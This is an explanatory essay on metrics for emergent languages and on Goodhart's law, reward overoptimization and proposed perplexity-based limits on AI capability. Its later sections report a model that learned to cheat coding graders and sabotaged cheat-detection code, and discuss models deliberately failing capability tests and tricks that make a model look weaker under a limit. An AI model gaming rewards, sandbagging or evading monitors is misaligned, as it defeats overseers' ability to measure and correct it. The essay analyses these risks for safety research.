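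This result suits a benchmark that isn't supposed to favor any language family. But it weakens the case for treating usefulness as similarity, because that case assumed that similar languages help each other. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky may have found a clearer pattern because they froze most of the network, whereas XferBench retrains all of it.

The prediction about size held in one comparison. Of two emergent languages from the same program, the one with 100 symbols and long messages scored 5.30, and the one with 6 symbols and shorter messages scored 5.37. However, the language from Yao and colleagues has 4,028 symbols and scored 5.36, almost the same as the 6-symbol language. Another language with the same 100 symbols and long messages also scored 5.36. It came from a harder game, in which the receiver had to reconstruct the object instead of choosing it, and the agents almost never got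 every attribute right. Vocabulary size and message length therefore can't explain the whole score.

For the translation test, Boldt and Mortensen trained another kind of model on each source, then trained it to translate English into French in three ways: full training, training only the embeddings, and training with less data and a lower learning rate. The correlations between XferBench and translation quality were −0.75, −0.84 and −0.79. They should be negative because a lower XferBench score is better.

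Much of this agreement comes from differences between groups, such as human languages and random symbols. The five emergent languages that XferBench scored between 5.36 and 5.38 had translation scores from 3.3 to 47.6 after full training, while French had 47.8. Boldt and Mortensen suspect that the high learning rate made training unstable, and the worst models did produce the same output for different inputs. With frozen networks, the correlation among the seven human languages alone works out to +0.59, though it should be negative. Languages related to French probably had an advantage in that test that XferBench isn't meant to measure.

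The emergent language that scored best on XferBench also did best among emergent languages in all three translation tests. So there is good evidence that XferBench separates human languages from other sources and can identify an unusually useful emergent language. There is much weaker evidence that it can rank ordinary emergent languages, whose scores differ very little.

### Why a perfectly compositional code can score badly

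Training on random symbols was worse than no training for each of the ten languages and in all three translation tests. It can leave the network's weights in a state from which human language is harder to learn. Yao and colleagues found the same with messages from an untrained sender.

Boldt and Mortensen point out that a perfectly compositional code could have a similar problem. In language A (ac, ad, bc and bd), each message gives a color and then a shape. If all four objects are equally common, c and d are equally likely after either a or b. A network can learn which letters belong in which position, but the first letter never helps it predict the second. The code therefore gives a network little to learn, though slightly more than random text would.

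The code's unpredictability comes partly from the objects it describes. If most of the red objects were circles, c would usually follow a, and the same code would be more predictable. Human text has many such regularities because the attributes of the things people talk about aren't combined at random.

XferBench also cannot measure whether a code is compositional, because its input doesn't include what the messages mean. Languages A and B assign the same four messages to different objects. If the objects are equally common, the two languages produce the same text and so get the same score, apart from random variation in training. This is true of all 24 ways of matching the messages to the four objects, compositional or not.

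Yao and colleagues compared 200 snapshots of agents from 20 training runs and found almost no correlation between an emergent language's topographic similarity and its usefulness for learning a human language (0.03 for Romanian and 0.003 for Hebrew).

Much of the benefit of training on emergent messages didn't depend on word order either. A model trained only on Romanian had a perplexity of 265. Pretraining on emergent messages lowered this to 198, and pretraining on the same messages with the symbols in each one shuffled lowered it to 211. About four fifths of the benefit therefore remained after shuffling for Romanian, and nearly nine tenths for Hebrew. The shuffled messages mainly preserved how often each symbol occurred and which symbols occurred together.

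### Searching for a better score

In 2025, Boldt and Mortensen searched for signalling games whose languages score well on XferBench. They varied ten settings, such as the size of the vocabulary and the number of distractors. Trying every combination of just three values per setting would take about 59,000 trials, so they used an algorithm that chooses new settings by comparing the best and worst trials so far.

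They also tested each language on Danish alone, which took about 40 minutes, a third of the time for the full benchmark. Danish scores were a nearly perfect substitute for full-benchmark scores, accounting for 97% of the variation even among human languages alone. Basque was a poor substitute, perhaps because scores on it ranged only from 6.01 to 6.17 in the original results, where Yao and colleagues' emergent language did as well as French. The four main searches ran 1,171 trials and took about 1,300 GPU-hours, and all the experiments together took about 5,500.

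Boldt and Mortensen then ran the full benchmark on the three best languages. These languages beat the strongest earlier emergent languages, as well as Hindi, but remained well behind French, Arabic and Mandarin. They also used about 1,000 symbols each, far more than most researchers' emergent languages (the median in ELCC is 10).

Beating Hindi on XferBench is less impressive than it sounds, because Hindi's score is at least partly a result of how the benchmark handles text. Its method of dividing text into tokens works badly for Hindi, which needed 2.1 million tokens for a text that took 900,000 in French and 470,000 in Mandarin. The benchmark allows every language 15 million tokens, so the network saw less than half as much Hindi text as French. When Boldt and Mortensen tried a different method that needed a similar number of tokens for each language, the three languages scored about the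 same, although French and Mandarin had dropped to Hindi's level.

Entropy also helps explain what the score measures. In a random search over settings, languages with higher entropy, meaning more varied symbols, tended to score better (a correlation of −0.57). Entropy thus accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Low-entropy languages almost always scored badly, but high entropy did not guarantee a good score. Random symbols, for example, have the highest possible entropy and got the worst score.

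Entropy takes seconds to compute, so Boldt and Mortensen tried maximizing it instead. The resulting languages did about as well as the best earlier emergent language, but significantly worse than those from the direct search. They suggest using entropy to discard unpromising languages before running the benchmark.

### The missing word-frequency curve

In human languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. The hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one, and there is a long tail of rare words. The high-scoring emergent languages had no such tail. Their common symbols had similar frequencies, followed by a sharp drop. Boldt and Mortensen found this unsurprising, because every object in the game was equally likely.

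XferBench apparently penalizes the absence of Zipf's law only weakly, if at all, even though the law is one of the best-known statistical features of human language. This agrees with Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's results, in which giving random words realistic frequencies lowered perplexity from 514 to 493, while placing them in matching pairs lowered it to about 170. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) also found that realistic frequencies helped when the text was otherwise random, but had mixed results when it had other structure.

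Boldt and Mortensen could fairly reply that they only meant similarity as neural networks process language, and that other measures can complement theirs. But these languages shouldn't be called the most human-like without that qualification, since the score barely measures a feature that most linguists would want included. Researchers could investigate by making some objects much more common than others, so that the messages follow Zipf's law, and seeing whether the score improves. Until someone does this, papers should report the frequency curve alongside the score.

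### Regenerating an image from a message

Other metrics compare messages with what they describe. Yao and colleagues trained a model to translate messages about photographs into English captions, and found that translation quality was a good predictor of how useful the messages were for learning Hebrew (a correlation of 0.83). But captions leave out much of what is in a photograph, so a message gets no credit for describing the rest.

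In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) avoid captions by turning the message back into an image. They want to measure visual reflection, which a language has if some decoder, independent of the original agents, can recover an image's visual content from its message.

They first trained two agents on a signalling game with photographs, using messages of eight symbols from an alphabet of 256. Next they adapted Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from English descriptions, to work from these messages instead. It then generated an image for each of 5,000 photographs that had played no part in training. If x_i is a photograph, m_i its message and G(m_i) the generated image, the score is

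(1/N) Σ_i s(G(m_i), x_i)

where s is the similarity between the two images according to a trained vision network. Like Fréchet Inception Distance, the score therefore depends on borrowed networks. Omoto and Taniguchi used three, and the table shows two of them.

| Input to the image generator | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.726 | 0.438 |
| Emergent messages | 0.638 | 0.247 |
| The same message every time | 0.492 | 0.031 |
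| Random messages | 0.485 | 0.022 |

The two negative controls are needed to interpret these numbers. Even images generated from random messages have a CLIP similarity of 0.485 to the originals, because the generator produces plausible photographs whatever its input. The emergent messages scored 63% of the way from the random-message baseline to human captions with CLIP, and 54% with DINOv2.

The DINOv2 column is partly circular, because DINOv2 also encodes the photographs for the sender. The sender's messages may favor whatever that network represents well. But the ranking was the same with the other two networks, so the circularity can't explain the whole result.

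Omoto and Taniguchi also compared their metric with others by testing whether each rated a photograph similar to a target as closer than a dissimilar one. When both candidates' messages were equally different from the target's, their metric was correct 78–80% of the time. Topographic similarity could do no better than chance, because the test had removed the only information it uses. The result shows that messages contain visual information that edit distance misses, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two metrics. The comparison with caption translation is more informative. Translation was slightly more accurate than their metric when the captions could help (74% against 71%) and less accurate when the two candidates' captions were almost equally similar to the target's (55% against 63%).

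The definition of visual reflection requires only that some decoder can recover the content, whereas the score comes from testing one image generator on new photographs. Suppose a sender gave every photograph its own arbitrary message. A complete lookup table could decode these messages perfectly, so the language would satisfy the definition. But the generator couldn't decode messages it hadn't seen in training, so the score would be low. A low score can therefore mean either that the messages lack visual information or that they encode it irregularly.

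EmCom-Diffusion and XferBench respond to almost opposite changes in a language. Randomly reassigning the messages to different photographs would leave the XferBench score unchanged, because the text would be the same, but the EmCom-Diffusion score should fall to about the level of random messages. Yao and colleagues' language would be a good one to test with both metrics, since its messages describe photographs and it had the best XferBench score in ELCC.

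## Metrics used as targets and limits

Boldt and Mortensen's evidence that XferBench scores track usefulness for translation came from languages that nobody had selected for their scores. That evidence applied less well to the results of their later search for games with better scores. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the same problem in British monetary policy in 1975. He observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. For example, a central bank might find that the money supply predicts spending, but that the link weakens when the bank starts to steer the money supply.

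### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can fail when it is used as a target. The mildest is regressional. A proxy reflects the property plus other things, such as luck, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose the proxy and the property are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.84. Systems that are 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy will then average 0.84 × 3 = 2.52 standard deviations above average on the property. Individual systems vary around 2.52 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.84²), or 0.54, so only about 19% of them reach 3. The property falls short of the proxy, but selecting for higher proxy scores still improves it, since systems at 4 on the proxy would average 3.36 on the property.

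The extremal mechanism can do more damage because a relation that holds over the ordinary range may fail at extreme values. In Boldt and Mortensen's search, languages with higher entropy tended to score better on XferBench, but random symbols, which have the highest entropy, scored worst.

In the causal mechanism, someone changes the proxy by means other than changing the property. Good essays may tend to be long because careful writers have more to say, but padding a bad essay doesn't improve it. The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company that wants a high rank on a benchmark can train its model on the questions if they are public.

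More evidence of the original kind helps mainly with the regressional shortfall, which a researcher can estimate from the correlation and allow for. Such evidence can't show what happens outside the range of the data, after someone intervenes, or once a company has a reason to cheat.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of answers and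 optimized a language model against these smaller models.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The simplest method generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method they found that

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. (The square of d is ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. If the peak came with the best of 10 answers, the formula would predict that the best of about 740 is no better than an answer picked at random.

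Larger reward models reached higher peaks. The experiment is good evidence for the rise and fall, but because the gold standard was itself a network, it is not good evidence for where the fall would begin with real people.

By 2025, developers also relied heavily on rewards from automatic tests, especially for code, and models learned to exploit those too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model at Anthropic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the grader counted as a pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the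 time.

### A proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued for using the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

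On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that safeguards would have to come before each increase in capability. Four days after OpenAI's call, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but described three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit.

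Log-perplexity is another name for the cross-entropy, or loss, that XferBench measures. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The log-perplexity is their average, 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39 ≈ 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 could compress 1,000 tokens of the test text to about 1,430 bits, and the model at 0.76 could compress them to about 1,100.

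Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

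### What counts as capability

The proposal starts from a definition of capability, or at least a theory of where it comes from. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. A better compressor must capture more of the data's regularities, including those that come from facts and reasoning. The property is therefore something like general intelligence, formulated as prediction.

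Perplexity does not measure capability relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. On this measure, AI overtook people years before it could do most of their work. To use perplexity for the limit, someone would have to decide separately which value corresponds to which distance above human ability.

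Whoever sets a target or limit must also choose which system to measure. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity in Pachocki's sense is a property of the model after pretraining, but people use the model after reinforcement learning, often with tools and time to reason. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar problem with laws based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

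### Tokens, bytes and test text

A perplexity score also depends on how the model's software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives the word "sandwich" a total probability of 1/16:

| Division of the word | Probability of each token | Perplexity per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1/16 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Two tokens | 1/4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Four tokens | 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The prediction is equally good in each row, but perplexity per token falls from 16 to 2. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total number of bits by the number of bytes in the text. The word takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits and has eight one-byte letters, so the result is 0.5 in every row.

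Differences between tokenizers matter for a limit shared between companies. Manheim, posting as Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to the limit. A change of tokenizer could also distort a single company's curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens and a higher loss on each, so an uncorrected switch would hide some progress.

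A model's score in bits per byte depends on the test text. OpenAI used a fixed set of code from its own codebase, kept out of training. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train on more code, so they could improve on this test without improving as much at other things. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, the best available check, tested open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three scores correlated strongly, which eases Ord's concern, but scores on individual datasets agreed less well, so a limit would be safer if it used several texts.

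Other companies would need a copy of OpenAI's private code to use it, and that copy might end up in someone's training data. For now, each company uses its own text and its own units. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the two curves can be compared by shape but not by height.

### Does equal perplexity mean equal capability?

Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the index scores in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the columnist 极客慢生活 gave the losses alongside the scores in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

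| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Finished models with equal perplexity do not necessarily have equal capability. The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index scores span 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Index scores also rose from 130 to 140 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while loss stayed nearly constant.

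Perplexity may measure a base model's potential, but that potential depends on the later training methods available. GPT-4.5, for example, could have beaten o3 if it had received o3's later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge. Kaplan also accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, a loss of about 0.90 corresponded to an index score of 127 when GPT-4o appeared and 149 by the time of o3, and nobody knows how much the next training method will add.

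Ivanov estimated the size of this effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used a linear formula to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. The index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, using the approach described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

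If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would roughly halve the rate of progress. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, but it used perplexity and date together, so this doesn't show how much perplexity alone would account for. The estimate also comes from a period without a cap. Companies that couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into later training, which could speed up the remaining progress, or they might reach the limit of what later training can get from the same base.

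A more direct test would take base models from several companies, all with the same bits per byte on the same texts, give them the same further training, and compare them on a wide range of tasks. Large differences would mean that perplexity misses something even about base models. Researchers could then let each company apply its best methods to every model. The spread in the results would show how much capability could still vary under a limit.

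### The case for the yardstick

Perplexity can be useful without being a complete measure, and Pachocki proposed combining it with others. The strongest alternative as a simple limit is training compute, but it has a worse problem, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted them. Perplexity reflects such efficiency improvements when they help pretraining.

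Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. Perplexity, by contrast, can keep falling as long as text contains anything left to predict, and using it doesn't require guessing in advance which new ability to test for.

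Perplexity has a mixed predictive record. It began to fall steeply in 2026, the year models started to solve famous mathematical problems, so it does seem to track something important. But Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Pachocki says the same about the range from 0.70 to 0.68. A warning that something will happen in that range could justify extra caution, but developers still wouldn't know what to prepare for. The extremal mechanism would also apply there, because all the evidence so far comes from models with a higher loss.

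Perplexity may be an especially good measure of what models can later do without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the two correlate strongly. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, so a limit on perplexity would restrict an ability that is hard to monitor.

Another advantage is that a base model predicting ordinary code has much less opportunity to fail deliberately, because nothing in the text marks it as a test. Pachocki expects models that recognize when they are being tested to become more common, and such a model could deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities.

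### When a low score is the goal

Most benchmark safeguards protect against inflated scores. A company near a limit would have the opposite incentive, to make its model look weaker than it is. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

A subtler trick would be to blur the probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, and its developer adds a step that lowers this to 0.5 and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.69, but the most likely token hasn't changed, so a program that always picks it will write the same text. Inspectors with access to the model could undo this by rescaling the probabilities. Kaplan is more worried about training changes that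 make the loss look worse without weakening the model, which he thinks would cost a company almost nothing.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define which uses of computing power to restrict, and require the definition to keep working even if companies adjust or relabel their activities to avoid it. That standard also suits limits on perplexity. Before anyone adopted a limit, one team would try to raise a model's loss while preserving its abilities, and another would try to detect the trick. Correlations from models whose developers had no reason to hide anything can't replace this test.

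Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would invest more in reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The shift to reinforcement learning would be a large-scale example of the causal mechanism, because the limit would hold perplexity steady while capability grew by another, possibly more dangerous, route.

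It is still unclear how much more dangerous extra reinforcement learning under a cap would be. The experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks supports the concern, but it only tested reinforcement learning in environments with known loopholes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could show whether the extra training would spread bad traits faster than better environments could remove them.

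Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. If crossing any one limit triggered the safeguards, a company would have to suppress every score at once to avoid them. But the additional measures need definitions too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of AI research that AI performs. That share could be very high while research went only slightly faster, because experiments would still have to wait for computers. A limit on the share of work and a limit on the speed of research could therefore take effect years apart.
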